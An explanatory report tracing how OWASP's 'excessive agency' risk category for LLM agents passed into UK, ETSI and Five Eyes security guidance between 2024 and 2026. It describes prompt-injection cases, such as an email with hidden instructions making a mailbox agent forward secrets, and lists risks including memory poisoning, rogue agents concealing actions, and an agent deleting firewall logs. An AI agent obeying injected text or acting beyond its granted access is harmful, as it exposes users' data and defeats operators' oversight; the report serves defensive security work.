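# How security practitioners' categories of AI agent risk entered government guidance, 2024 to 2026

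## What security practitioners mean by excessive agency

Excessive agency is a category of security weakness in software built around large language models, the programs that generate text in systems such as ChatGPT. An application has this weakness when its developers give the model more ways to act on other systems than the job requires, so that a wrong or manipulated output can cause a damaging action. The name comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation whose volunteers publish ranked lists of the most serious software risks. OWASP included excessive agency in its first list for language-model applications in 2023, and cybersecurity agencies and standards bodies have since adopted the idea and its remedies in their own guidance.

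### Agents, tools and permissions

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, a developer connects it to ordinary software and describes to the model the functions that software can run, such as searching a mailbox, querying a database or posting a message. When the model's output contains a request for one of these functions, the software runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then generates its next output. Such a function or interface is called a tool, or in older texts a "plugin" or "extension". An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions over several steps, using tools. For example, an agent asked to settle an overdue invoice might search the mailbox for the bill, look up the supplier in a database and call a payment tool, without anyone specifying that sequence in advance.

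Each of an agent's tools connects to another system under some identity, usually an account or an access token. A permission is an action that system allows the identity to take, such as reading, writing or deleting. A tool may include a delete function that its account isn't permitted to use, and an account may have permission to delete even though no tool uses it. Autonomy, which is separate from both tools and permissions, is how far the agent decides for itself how to pursue a goal. It depends on the agent's instructions and on how often a person has to approve a step.

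These distinctions matter for security because outsiders can influence what a model outputs. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which attackers typed commands into form fields, but programmers largely solved it with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart. Jason Soroko of the certificate company Sectigo told ReversingLabs, a software security firm, that language models have no equivalent, because instructions and data arrive through the same channel. Every defence therefore makes a successful injection less likely but still possible. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list for language models, recalled in the same article that prompt injection had at first seemed comparable to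 SQL injection and mostly avoidable with enough care, a view he no longer holds.

### Who writes the lists

Developers are free to ignore OWASP's lists, which are influential because many practitioners support them. OWASP's GenAI Security Project, which deals with language models, has more than 30,000 members on LinkedIn, including developers, researchers, technology vendors and government participants, according to a September 2026 press release (OWASP, 2026). Hundreds of practitioners give their views on which risks matter most for each edition of the list, and until 2026 the ranking was based only on their judgement.

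Companies that sell security products sponsor the project and employ some of its leaders. Wilson is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, a security company, and Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems …*, advises reading his recommendations with both roles in mind. Vendors of agent security benefit when excessive agency ranks high, so the ranking calls for some caution. There is less reason to doubt the definition, since anyone can check it against a system's design.

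### Three root causes

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines the weakness as whatever allows damaging actions to follow from "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs" of a model, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The cause might be a hallucination (a confident but false output), a badly written prompt, a poor model, an injection, or another agent that an attacker has compromised. Because the definition focuses on what the surrounding system lets the model's error do, a better model makes the damage rarer but does not remove the weakness. OWASP has a separate category, improper output handling, for applications that pass on a model's output without enough scrutiny.

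OWASP traces excessive agency to one or more of three root causes.

Excessive functionality means an agent has tools, or functions within a tool, that its task does not require. In OWASP's example, a developer wants an agent to read documents from a repository and picks a third-party tool that can also modify and delete them. A team may also try out a tool during development, replace it with a better one and accidentally leave the first available to the agent. In other cases, a tool meant to run one specific operating system command fails to block other commands.

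A tool has excessive permissions when the account it runs under allows more than the tool needs. For example, a tool that only has to read data might connect to a database with an account that can also update, insert and delete records. OWASP gives a second example, in which a tool meant to fetch one user's files logs in with a privileged account that can open every user's files. Security engineers call this pattern the confused deputy.

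An agent has excessive autonomy when it can take a consequential step without being checked first. OWASP's example is a tool that deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation.

OWASP lists eight measures to address these causes. Three limit functionality. Developers should give the agent as few tools as possible, strip each tool to the functions it needs, and avoid open-ended tools, such as one that runs any command or fetches any web address. An agent that has to write output to a file should get a tool that only writes files, because a general command tool would let it do almost anything the machine allows. Two measures limit permissions. An agent that recommends products should have read-only access to the products table and no access to other tables, and the database should enforce that limit through the account's rights. An agent acting for a particular user should use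 that user's identity, with the narrowest rights that suffice. To limit autonomy, OWASP asks that a person approve high-impact actions. The remaining two measures apply generally. The systems that receive an agent's requests should check every request against policy instead of relying on the model to determine whether an action is allowed, and developers should follow ordinary secure-coding practice, especially cleaning inputs.

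### The mailbox assistant

An example shows how the causes combine. A personal assistant application has access to someone's mailbox to summarise incoming email. The task only requires reading messages, but the tool the developer chose can also send them. An attacker emails the user a message containing hidden instructions. When the model reads it, the agent searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards what it finds to the attacker.

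OWASP offers three remedies, which can be used separately or together, and each stops the attack at a different point. The first removes the excess functionality by replacing the tool with one that can only read mail. The model may still try to send a message, but no function exists to send it. The second removes the excess permission by having the application log in to the mail service with a read-only scope through OAuth, a standard way of granting an application limited access to an account. The tool still has a send function, but the mail service rejects the request, even if the tool's own code is faulty. The third removes the excess autonomy by requiring the user to review each drafted message and press "send". It leaves both the function and the permission in place, and works only as long as the user reads the drafts.

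None of the three measures stops the injection itself. An assistant with read-only access can still write a false summary if it follows injected instructions. If it also has a tool that fetches web addresses, an attacker could try to send data out by including it in an address, which is another reason for OWASP's advice against open-ended tools.

OWASP separates these remedies from two measures that, by its account, limit the damage from excessive agency but do not prevent it. Logging and monitoring let the operator see undesirable actions and respond. Rate limits cap how many actions an agent can take in a given period, which gives someone time to notice. OWASP proposes rate limits in both the 2023 and 2025 versions of its mailbox example, but how much they help depends on the attack. In the 2023 version, which survives in a copy of the original entry, *LLM08*, the attacker uses the mailbox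 to send spam, and the harm grows with the number of messages. In the 2025 version, the attacker wants confidential information, and a single forwarded message may be enough.

### The rule of 1975

The core of this advice is half a century old. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder of MIT, listed design principles for secure systems. One of them, least privilege, holds that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder valued this rule chiefly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors, and they compared it to the military practice of sharing secrets only with people who need to know them. Another principle, complete mediation, requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized. OWASP uses the same term for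 its demand that downstream systems check each of an agent's requests.

Much of what the practitioners wrote therefore applies the old rule to agents. The rule suits agents well because it never depended on why a program misbehaves. The practitioners' additions address differences between agents and the programs of 1975.

The first addition is to consider functionality separately from permissions. Conventional software calls a function where a programmer wrote the call, so an unneeded delete function rarely runs. An agent chooses among the functions available to it, and a planted instruction can make it choose the wrong one. It could therefore call any unneeded function, even when the permissions behind that function look reasonable.

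OWASP also added a limit on autonomy. Least privilege restricts what a program may do but does not address whether a person should review an action first. If an agent's job includes sending mail or deleting files, restricting its tools or permissions cannot remove those dangerous abilities, because the task requires them. Human approval is then the only one of the three mailbox remedies still available.

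Finally, the practitioners specified that the check on an agent's actions must sit outside the model. A developer can write "never delete anything" into a model's instructions, but a successful injection can override it. OWASP therefore wants the decision made in a database, a mail server or some other component that does not follow natural-language instructions. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, told ReversingLabs that the permissions around a model can be deterministic even though the model behaves probabilistically.

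### From eighth place to third

Excessive agency was number eight, LLM08, in the 2023 list, number six in the 2025 list and number three in the list that OWASP published in early August 2026. Its substance changed much less than its rank. *LLM08* already contains the three root causes given in the later editions and seven of the eight preventive measures in the 2025 edition. The main revision was to the advice on human approval. In 2023 OWASP told developers to have a person approve "all actions", although its own example of excessive autonomy covered only high-impact ones. The 2025 edition asks for approval of "high-impact actions", matching the example. This makes the advice workable, since an agent that stops for permission at every step saves little labour, but developers must decide which actions are high-impact. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by a penetration-testing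 firm, lists sending, deleting, paying, deploying code and changing permissions. Wilson's criterion, as Constantin reports it, is whether an action is hard to reverse.

The 2026 edition has 122 pages, up from 46 in the previous one, yet Citadelo found the mitigations for excessive agency little changed. OWASP's press release confirms the new rank, quoting Michael Bargury, co-founder of the agent-security company Zenity, who calls excessive agency "now number three" and the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with the OWASP project, gives the complete order, with prompt injection first, disclosure of sensitive information second and excessive agency third. Only unbounded consumption, in which an attacker runs up enormous computing costs, climbed further,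 from tenth to sixth.

The stated reason for the rise is that organisations now deploy agents widely and that damage is occurring in those deployments. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security-testing software company Invicti, contrasts a chat interface with a model that can modify files, send emails and use cloud services with the privileges of the person who deployed it. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when OWASP first drew up the list.

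For 2026 the project also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. The automated classifiers it built found 6,639 of them detailed enough to sort into categories. The practitioners' vote still counted for three quarters of the final ranking, and the incident data counted for one quarter. The project leaders reasoned that a single noisy year of data should be able to move an entry if the vote and the data differed widely, but should not overturn the vote on its own.

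The caution seems justified, because a count of public incidents measures several things at once. On the incident record alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP's explanation, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That is plausible, but the same explanation could be used to defend a favoured ranking against any unwelcome count. Excessive agency does not need it, since the vote and the incident record agree. Incidents are still hard to classify, though. An attack like the one on the mailbox assistant begins as a prompt injection and does its harm through excessive agency, so the numbers for both categories depend on which label a classifier gives it. The data therefore support the claim that agents with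 too much access cause real losses more strongly than they support an exact rank for excessive agency.

### OWASP's lists for agents

While excessive agency was rising through OWASP's general list, another group inside OWASP, the Agentic Security Initiative, began to write about agents in particular. It published its first guide, *Agentic AI: Threats and Mitigations* (2025), on 17 February and revised it that December. The guide catalogues threats to agents and countermeasures. Its Creative Commons licence lets anyone, including a government, adapt the text for any purpose, provided they credit it and share the result on the same terms.

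The Top 10 for Agentic Applications followed on 10 December 2025, after more than a year of work and input from over 100 contributors, according to OWASP (2025). In the launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, its leaders Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) wrote that the project had already covered excessive agency, but they felt they had to go deeper. Their ten entries break excessive agency into more specific failures and add several that the older category did not cover.

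| Entry | What goes wrong | Incident the leaders cite |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden instructions turn an agent to an attacker's purpose | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | An agent puts a legitimate tool to destructive use | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | Leaked credentials let an agent operate far beyond its intended scope | |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Attackers poison components that the agent loads while it runs | GitHub MCP exploit |
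| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Plain-language input leads the agent to run hostile code | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | Planted content in an agent's memory alters its later behaviour | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages misdirect groups of agents | |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | A false signal spreads through automated pipelines and grows | |
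| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Polished explanations lead people to approve harmful actions | |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent acts on aims of its own or conceals what it does | Replit |

Two of these entries expose limits in the earlier remedies. Tool misuse involves a legitimate tool that the agent may well need, so a rule against needless tools does not prevent it. Human-agent trust exploitation weakens the approval step, because the person who is supposed to catch the bad action reads a confident justification and approves it. This is a problem because approval is the remaining safeguard when the task itself requires a dangerous power. The 2026 general list now refers readers to the agentic one for such risks. Invicti describes the boundary as one between a model that serves as a component in an application and a model that is an actor, with tools, memory and consequences that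 follow from its choices.

Government experts reviewed the agentic list before any government borrowed from it. Sotiropoulos and colleagues name Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards institute, among the members of their expert review board, along with researchers from the Alan Turing Institute and staff of Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco. They also report extensive review by national cybersecurity agencies. Similar wording in a later official document may therefore come from people who worked on both texts rather than from officials who read the published list.

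The agentic list also introduced the phrase "least agency". HUMAN Security, a company that screens automated web traffic, says the document opens with two design principles, least agency and observability, and that least agency means giving agents no more autonomy than the business problem justifies. Aikido, a code-security vendor, describes the principle as the minimum autonomy an agent requires for "safe, bounded tasks". Auth0, an identity company, describes it as a step beyond least privilege that is needed because agents introduce autonomy as a new variable.

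Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, thinks this advice is mistaken. He told ReversingLabs that security teams who hear they must contain the damage will add another gate or approval step, but an agent generates its behaviour afresh in each run, so nobody can approve it in advance. He would rather build systems that detect failures quickly and repair themselves, which takes more agency: "The cure for excessive agency is more agency — pointed at the right thing." His argument has some force against step-by-step approval but much less against limits on permissions, which do not require anyone to predict what an agent will do. An agent whose account lacks delete rights, for example, cannot use that account to delete anything. Self-repairing systems also cannot undo some failures, such as sending a confidential email to an attacker.

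Another reason autonomy is harder to limit than access is that it is harder to check. An auditor can see whether a database account has the right to delete records, but no comparable setting shows how much autonomy an agent has. The vendors' two renderings of least agency also set different standards for how much autonomy is justified. If the standard is the business problem, a firm with thousands of refunds to process each day could justify an agent that pays them unsupervised. If the task must also be safe and bounded, the firm would first have to show what happens when someone tricks the agent into paying the wrong person.

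## How to tell borrowed guidance from a binding rule

Readers can easily confuse whether officials took their advice on limiting an AI agent's access from OWASP with whether anyone has to follow it. A department can copy OWASP's wording into a leaflet that binds nobody, and a legislature can restrict agents' access without knowing about OWASP's "excessive agency" category.

### Evidence of borrowing

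Uptake means that a practitioner category, such as excessive agency, appears in an official document. Evidence of uptake can be a citation, distinctive wording or a matching structure.

A citation is the most direct evidence of borrowing if it points to a specific passage. An official who refers readers to OWASP's entry on excessive agency has evidently consulted that entry. A general reference to OWASP is much weaker evidence, because the foundation publishes many lists and guides. Readers also can't tell from a long bibliography which source shaped which sentence.

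Shared wording is evidence of borrowing when practitioners coined the term. OWASP coined "excessive agency" and "least agency", so an official who uses either in OWASP's sense probably got it from OWASP, perhaps indirectly. Words like "access", "permission" and "oversight" are too widely used to show borrowing.

The way guidance groups risks can be evidence that it borrowed from another source, even when the wording differs. OWASP sorts the causes of excessive agency into functionality, permissions and autonomy. A government body could just as well sort the same risks by type of attacker or stage of development, so if its guidance used OWASP's division, that would suggest borrowing. It would not be proof, since engineers who study the same problem may arrive at the same division independently.

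Least privilege is the rule most easily mistaken for a borrowing from OWASP. NIST's general catalogue of security controls included it long before anyone built agents on language models, and officials writing about agents would very likely have recommended it even if OWASP had never published a list, so its presence alone does not show borrowing. Better evidence would be something the practitioners added to the old rule, such as treating an agent's functions separately from its permissions, or checking its actions outside the model. Human approval, another of their additions, is weaker evidence because it has a separate history in data protection law.

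### Routes from practitioners to officials

A public consultation is the most open way for a practitioner's category to reach officials. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) held one on AI cyber security from May to August 2024, and anyone, including practitioners, could comment on the draft code. But according to DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, the department had already based the draft on guidelines that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in November 2023 with American and other partners.

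Officials can also review practitioners' work before publication, as Apostol Vassilev of NIST did with OWASP's list for agents. OWASP's press release on the list names the European Commission among the bodies represented on the review board, but it is unclear who represented the Commission. The press release may be referring to Alejandro Saucedo of the Linux Foundation, a board member described in slides by the OWASP GenAI Security Project as an adviser to the UN and the EU, but an outside adviser does not speak for the Commission.

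Someone from an agency who sat on the board saw the text and could have influenced it, but that doesn't mean the agency endorsed it. A reviewer from NIST may also have brought NIST's vocabulary into OWASP's list, rather than taking OWASP's back to NIST. The board reviewed a list that came out in December 2025, so its work cannot explain a government document from January 2025.

A third route is through standards committees, where practitioners help write the official text, so their ideas may enter it without a citation. Rob van der Veer founded the AI Exchange, a separate OWASP guide to AI security, in 2022. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* notes that he also works on ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard for AI security threats. EU member states elected him co-editor in the European standards bodies' work for the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI.

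### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), a paper on international law, offers a useful way to judge the force of a rule. It grades how law-like a rule is on three dimensions. Obligation means that the rule legally binds the people or states it addresses, so others can judge their conduct against it in legal terms. Precision means that the rule defines unambiguously what they have to do. Delegation means that third parties, such as courts or agencies, have authority to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes. Each is a matter of degree, and a rule can be high on one and low on another.

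| Example | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Early European competition rules | High | Low | High |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | High | High | Low |
| Technical standards | Low | High | Low |
| Group of 7 | Low | Low | Low |

The gradings come from Abbott and colleagues, who warn against reading them as a strict ranking. They illustrate precision with two traffic rules. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" and "do not drive recklessly" can bind drivers equally, but with the speed limit a legislature decides in advance what is unacceptable, while the recklessness rule leaves that decision to a court that looks at the facts afterwards. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, works like the recklessness rule. Its ban on conspiracies "in restraint of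 trade" is vague, but it is hard law because courts and agencies have made it more exact through precedent.

A technical standard can be widely followed without being legally binding. The standard for A4 paper sets the sheet size at 210 by 297 millimetres. A printer who uses another size breaks no law, but most follow the standard because everyone else does.

Precision is also different from strictness. Abbott and colleagues point out that a sign reading "drive slowly" may slow traffic more than a limit of 55 miles per hour if drivers on that road would normally do 50. Vagueness does most harm when delegation is also missing, because the people a rule should govern then usually interpret it for themselves. Abbott and colleagues were writing about states, but the point applies equally to a company deciding how much access its own agent needs.

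A criterion for AI agents is binding if a named party must meet it by law or contract, it is precise enough that the party can fail it, and someone has the power to judge and enforce the result. This definition does not cover whether anyone complies. A voluntary text can have the same content as a statute, and companies may follow it more faithfully.

### The UK code's rule on permissions

The UK's voluntary code is hard to classify because its sources are mixed and its wording suggests more legal force than it has. DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), published on 31 January, sets out thirteen principles. They apply mainly to "Developers", who create or adapt AI models and systems, and "System Operators", who deploy them.

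Provision 2.6 is the rule on agents' access. When an AI system interacts with other systems or data sources, Developers and System Operators "shall ensure" that its permissions on them are "only provided as required for functionality and are risk assessed". An assistant that only summarises email, for example, may be given permission to read email but not to send it.

The weak point is the word "functionality", because the developer being assessed decides what it covers. If the developer decides that the assistant should also answer routine messages, it needs permission to send them, and the provision no longer forbids that permission. Provision 2.1 helps a little by requiring the developer or operator to document the business requirement before deciding to create the system. A reviewer can compare the permissions with that record, but a broadly written requirement will justify broad permissions.

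Borrowing from OWASP is hard to establish from the code alone. The code cites "OWASP 2024" at the head of ten of its thirteen principles, but always with other sources. Principle 2, which contains the rule on permissions, cites twelve others, including the NCSC, OpenAI and the G7. The code never uses the phrase "excessive agency". It uses "least privilege" in provision 6.3, but only for the separate environments in which developers build and tune models, which is a traditional use of the rule.

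The code's structure resembles OWASP's too loosely to outweigh the code's known descent from the NCSC's guidelines. Besides the rule on permissions, the code has provisions on "superfluous functionalities" and on human oversight, which correspond roughly to OWASP's other two root causes. However, these provisions are scattered across different principles, and the one on functionality concerns the model rather than the tools around it. OWASP worries about a mail tool that can send when the agent only needs to read. DSIT gives the example of a model that can process several kinds of input, such as text and images, in a system that uses only one.

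### What the implementation guide takes from OWASP

The companion guide is the most direct link between security practitioners and government guidance, because a practitioner who later helped lead OWASP's list for agents drafted it. DSIT commissioned it from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos, and officials from the department and the NCSC reviewed each draft. Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025), a security vendor's newsletter, describes him that December as a board member of OWASP's GenAI project and co-lead of its agentic initiative. Those titles postdate the guide, so they do not show what position he held at OWASP when he wrote it.

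Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* lists excessive agency among the common threats to AI systems and defines it in the glossary. In discussing the rule on permissions, he explains that agents' actions are not fully predictable and that attackers may coerce agents, so developers need to take "extreme care" when setting up accounts for them. He recommends assessing every state the model might get into, including those its designers did not expect.

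Sotiropoulos then works through four scenarios. In the one about a chatbot connected to outside services, such as a booking system, the developer applies least privilege to each connection and examines what would happen if the chatbot used them in the wrong order. The developer also checks the design for excessive agency "as defined in OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications". Finally, he suggests listing every connection with its permissions and asking a security specialist what harm the connections could do to the organisation.

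This is uptake by both citation and distinctive wording, and the confounder cannot explain it. The same entry refers readers to NCSC guidance on access control in cloud services and on zero trust, an approach to network security that does not trust users or devices merely because they are inside the network. That guidance could be the source of the advice on least privilege, but the review against excessive agency could only have come from OWASP.

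The glossary changes the idea, however. It defines excessive agency as an AI system being able to make decisions or take actions "beyond its intended scope". OWASP's definition starts from the damage that follows a wrong or manipulated output. The definitions can give different results when the intended scope is itself dangerous. OWASP's example of excessive autonomy involves a tool meant to delete documents, so the glossary's definition would not clearly cover it. Readers who follow the guide's link get OWASP's fuller version.

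The guide also cites excessive agency for the provision on superfluous functionality, where the advice is mostly about the model, such as blocking speech features in a text-only chatbot. It does not cite excessive agency for human oversight, where its main reference is Article 22 of the UK's data protection regulation, which protects people from significant decisions made solely by automated means. The oversight advice still resembles OWASP's. A person can cancel a chatbot's order for office supplies afterwards, but an operator must approve personalised packages for customers before they go out, because the legal and reputational risks are higher. This could come from OWASP's rule about high-impact actions, but data protection law explains it just as well. The evidence that the guide drew on OWASP is therefore good for permissions, weaker for functionality and inconclusive for autonomy.

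### "Shall" in a standard nobody has to follow

DSIT always intended the code to become an international standard, and took it to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), one of Europe's recognised standards bodies. ETSI published it in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. National standards organisations considered it between September and December, and on 8 December ETSI adopted it as a European standard, EN 304 223. The rule on permissions, its wording unchanged, is provision 5.1.2-6 of ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

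The standard shows less of OWASP's influence than the guide does. It refers to the OWASP AI Exchange where the code had "OWASP 2024" and, like the code, does not use the phrase "excessive agency". The phrase does appear in ETSI's edition of the implementation guide, *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a technical report numbered TR 104 128. That edition keeps the review against OWASP's definition but drops the warning about "extreme care". The original warning contained the word "must", which ETSI's rules forbid in its documents except in quotations, so ETSI may have cut the warning more to follow its drafting rules than because it had changed its mind.

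ETSI's standards use "shall" to mark requirements. DSIT uses the word in the same way and defines it as "a requirement for the voluntary Code". In standards, a "shall" applies only to those who claim conformity, even though the text doesn't state that condition. A company can therefore give its agent an administrator's account without breaking any rule, unless it claims to meet the standard. In that case the claim is false, and a customer who relied on it may have a legal complaint.

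"Should", by contrast, marks a recommendation that a conforming company may decline. The standard's limits on agents are not equally binding. The limit on permissions uses "shall". Developers "shall manage" the risks of superfluous functionality, but they may keep the extra functions. On autonomy, they "should" build in the capability for human oversight, and they "shall" support it with technical measures only if they rely on oversight to control a risk. A company could therefore conform to EN 304 223 while running an agent whose actions nobody approves.

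ETSI's technical report is even less binding. Its list of defined verbs leaves out "shall", which appears only when the report quotes the standard. The review against excessive agency, the one clear borrowing from OWASP, is therefore an example of how to meet a requirement, not a requirement itself. Sotiropoulos had already said in the UK guide that companies could meet the provisions by other means. An auditor could not fail a company for never having looked at OWASP's list.

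The rule on permissions is low on obligation and delegation, but its precision is harder to judge. Hall's *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, written for DSIT, describes the standard as a set of "clear, testable requirements". That is fair for half of the rule, since an auditor can check whether a risk assessment exists. The other half is less precise because an auditor must decide whether the agent needs each permission, and the standard provides no measure of need.

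### What could make the standard bind

A contract is the simplest way to turn a voluntary standard into an obligation. If a hospital buys an AI system on condition that it meets EN 304 223, excessive permissions become a breach of contract that the hospital can enforce in court. Hall expects organisations to cite the standard in procurement and in their requirements for suppliers. The standard encourages this, because a company that uses an outside provider "should ensure" that the provider also adheres to it, and the implementation guide advises asking cloud and model providers for evidence. Some commercial contracts may already contain such a clause, which would bind only the companies that signed it, but most of these contracts are private.

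Certification would provide the missing check on whether a system conforms. The UK guide deliberately leaves out how to verify conformity because standards bodies have their own process for writing such specifications. ETSI has assigned that task to a companion document on conformance assessment, TS 104 216. ETSI's security standard for internet-connected consumer devices also has a companion specification for assessments. Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* quotes Germany's federal security office as valuing that specification because it makes test results comparable. For agents, an assessment method could make it clearer which permissions are needed, for instance by requiring a written reason for each one. But a certificate remains optional until a customer or a law requires it.

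A reference in law would apply to everyone the law covers. Companies remain free to ignore EN 304 223, even though it has been adopted as a European standard. Adoption set a deadline only for national standards bodies, which had until 30 September 2026 to publish it as a national standard or endorse it, and to withdraw any standard that conflicted with it. Estonia's standards body, EVS, put its version into effect on 31 December 2025, and its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists "None" under related directives or regulations.

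The UK government has kept the code separate from its plans for legislation. DSIT's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* promises binding requirements only for the "handful of companies" that develop the most powerful AI systems, which excludes most of the organisations that connect agents to mailboxes and databases. When it published the code, DSIT (2025) committed to updating both the code and the guide to mirror ETSI's versions, so ETSI's committee now largely decides what the voluntary text contains.

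The EU offers a stronger form of legal reference. When the European Commission recognises a standard in the EU's Official Journal as supporting a particular law, products that meet the standard are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Such a standard, called a harmonised standard, stays voluntary, but a company that departs from it has to show compliance in some other way. Slides in NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard* give alignment with the EU's AI Act as the reason for turning the British specification into a European standard.

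European standards bodies are preparing a different standard on AI cyber security for the EU AI Act, CEN/CENELEC's *prEN 18282*. It went out for formal comment in May 2026 and has a listed publication date of 12 January 2027. Its entry links it to the Act but marks it as not yet harmonised. There is no sign of a legal reference to EN 304 223 by late 2026, in the UK or the EU, and a separate standard for the Act would make one less likely.

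## Least privilege in cybersecurity agencies' advisories

In November 2023, cybersecurity agencies' joint guidelines on AI had only one line about limiting the actions an AI system can trigger. By May 2026, six agencies had written a guide to AI agents, and the first risk they discussed was an agent with more access than it needs.

### One line in 2023

DSIT based its draft code on the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*. The UK's NCSC and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led the work on these guidelines, which the Australian Signals Directorate (2023) also published. They apply to every kind of machine learning, and one line in the chapter on secure design concerns systems that act. If an AI component has to trigger actions, such as changing files or sending output to another system, its provider should apply "appropriate restrictions to the possible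 actions", with fail-safes outside the AI if necessary. The agencies do not explain which restrictions are appropriate.

Least privilege appears in a different line of that chapter, among examples of how users should interact with an AI system. There it means limiting access to the system's functions, so it seems to restrict users, not the system itself. A company could follow this advice by letting only its finance team use an assistant's payment feature and still leave the assistant's own account able to pay anyone.

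Five months later, *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and six other agencies, had much the same emphasis. It advises organisations that run another company's model on their own premises or in a private cloud. The agencies worry most about someone stealing or tampering with the model. The access controls they recommend are meant to keep unauthorised people away from it, and they suggest that no one acting alone should be able to reach the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). They mention least privilege only in the closing summary, alongside defence in depth (layering several protections).

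This emphasis suits a model that only answers questions, which may leak secrets but cannot delete a database. The agencies cited two OWASP documents in their advice on threat modelling, the practice of working out in advance how someone might attack a system. These were a governance checklist and a list of machine-learning risks, not the list that introduced excessive agency. The citations show that officials were reading OWASP's work by early 2024, but not that they had adopted excessive agency as a category.

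### Limiting the system's own access

In 2025 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and its French counterpart, ANSSI, applied least privilege to the AI system itself in a joint paper on zero trust for systems built on language models. Under zero trust, a database should not accept a request merely because it comes from the company's own assistant. ANSSI's summary page, *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), lists three of the paper's recommendations: limiting the system's access rights as needed, making its decisions transparent and having people supervise critical ones.

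BSI also agrees with the practitioners that nobody can reliably stop prompt injection. In a separate guide to such attacks, it found no "single bullet proof solution" and considered agents especially at risk, according to The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*.

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries applied similar reasoning to operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as dams, water treatment works and traffic signals. Their guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025), explicitly covers AI agents. The agencies prefer designs in which the control network sends data out to the AI system, so that the AI never has a standing connection into the network. For example, a model that predicts when a generator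 will fail can work from exported sensor readings, so an attacker who takes over the model has no open connection to the generator.

This enforces least privilege through the layout of the network. It works well for prediction, which only requires reading data, but it can't help when the AI must adjust the equipment. For that case, the agencies advise operators to limit the AI's active control unless a person is in the loop. They also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because the models may be unreliable and can invent information.

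The agencies also direct operators to ETSI's standard and its implementation guide. Anyone who follows that reference will find OWASP's definition of excessive agency only indirectly, through ETSI.

### Five classes of risk

On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with CISA and the NSA from the United States and the national cyber security centres of the UK, Canada and New Zealand. The guide was the first full treatment of agents by these agencies, whose countries make up the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. It mainly concerns agents built on language models, and it sorts their risks into five classes, each with a scenario.

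| Class | What goes wrong | The agencies' scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its work requires, or an attacker takes over its identity | An attacker uses a procurement agent to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | Developers or operators set up components, permission checks or network boundaries badly | A support agent relies on an old authorisation, and an attacker moves on to billing and refunds |
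| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, deceives people or follows an attacker's instructions | An update agent deletes firewall logs because an insider adds this to a request for a patch |
| Structural | Errors spread between connected agents, tools and data sources | Agents accept one another's false outputs, and one of them picks a malicious tool |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an action or who is responsible | Several agents reach a wrong result together, and scattered logs hide the cause |

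Privilege is one of the five risk classes, but broad access also causes much of the damage in two of the other scenarios. The support agent received broad access when it started up. The update agent could write anywhere in the file system, although it only needed to install patches. If the organisation had denied it write access to the firewall logs, it would have been unable to carry out the insider's request. The agencies write that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce.

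### The procurement agent

In the scenario for privilege risks, an organisation has an agent approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid delays, it grants the agent broad access to the financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews those permissions only when it deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs and trust its actions without checking them.

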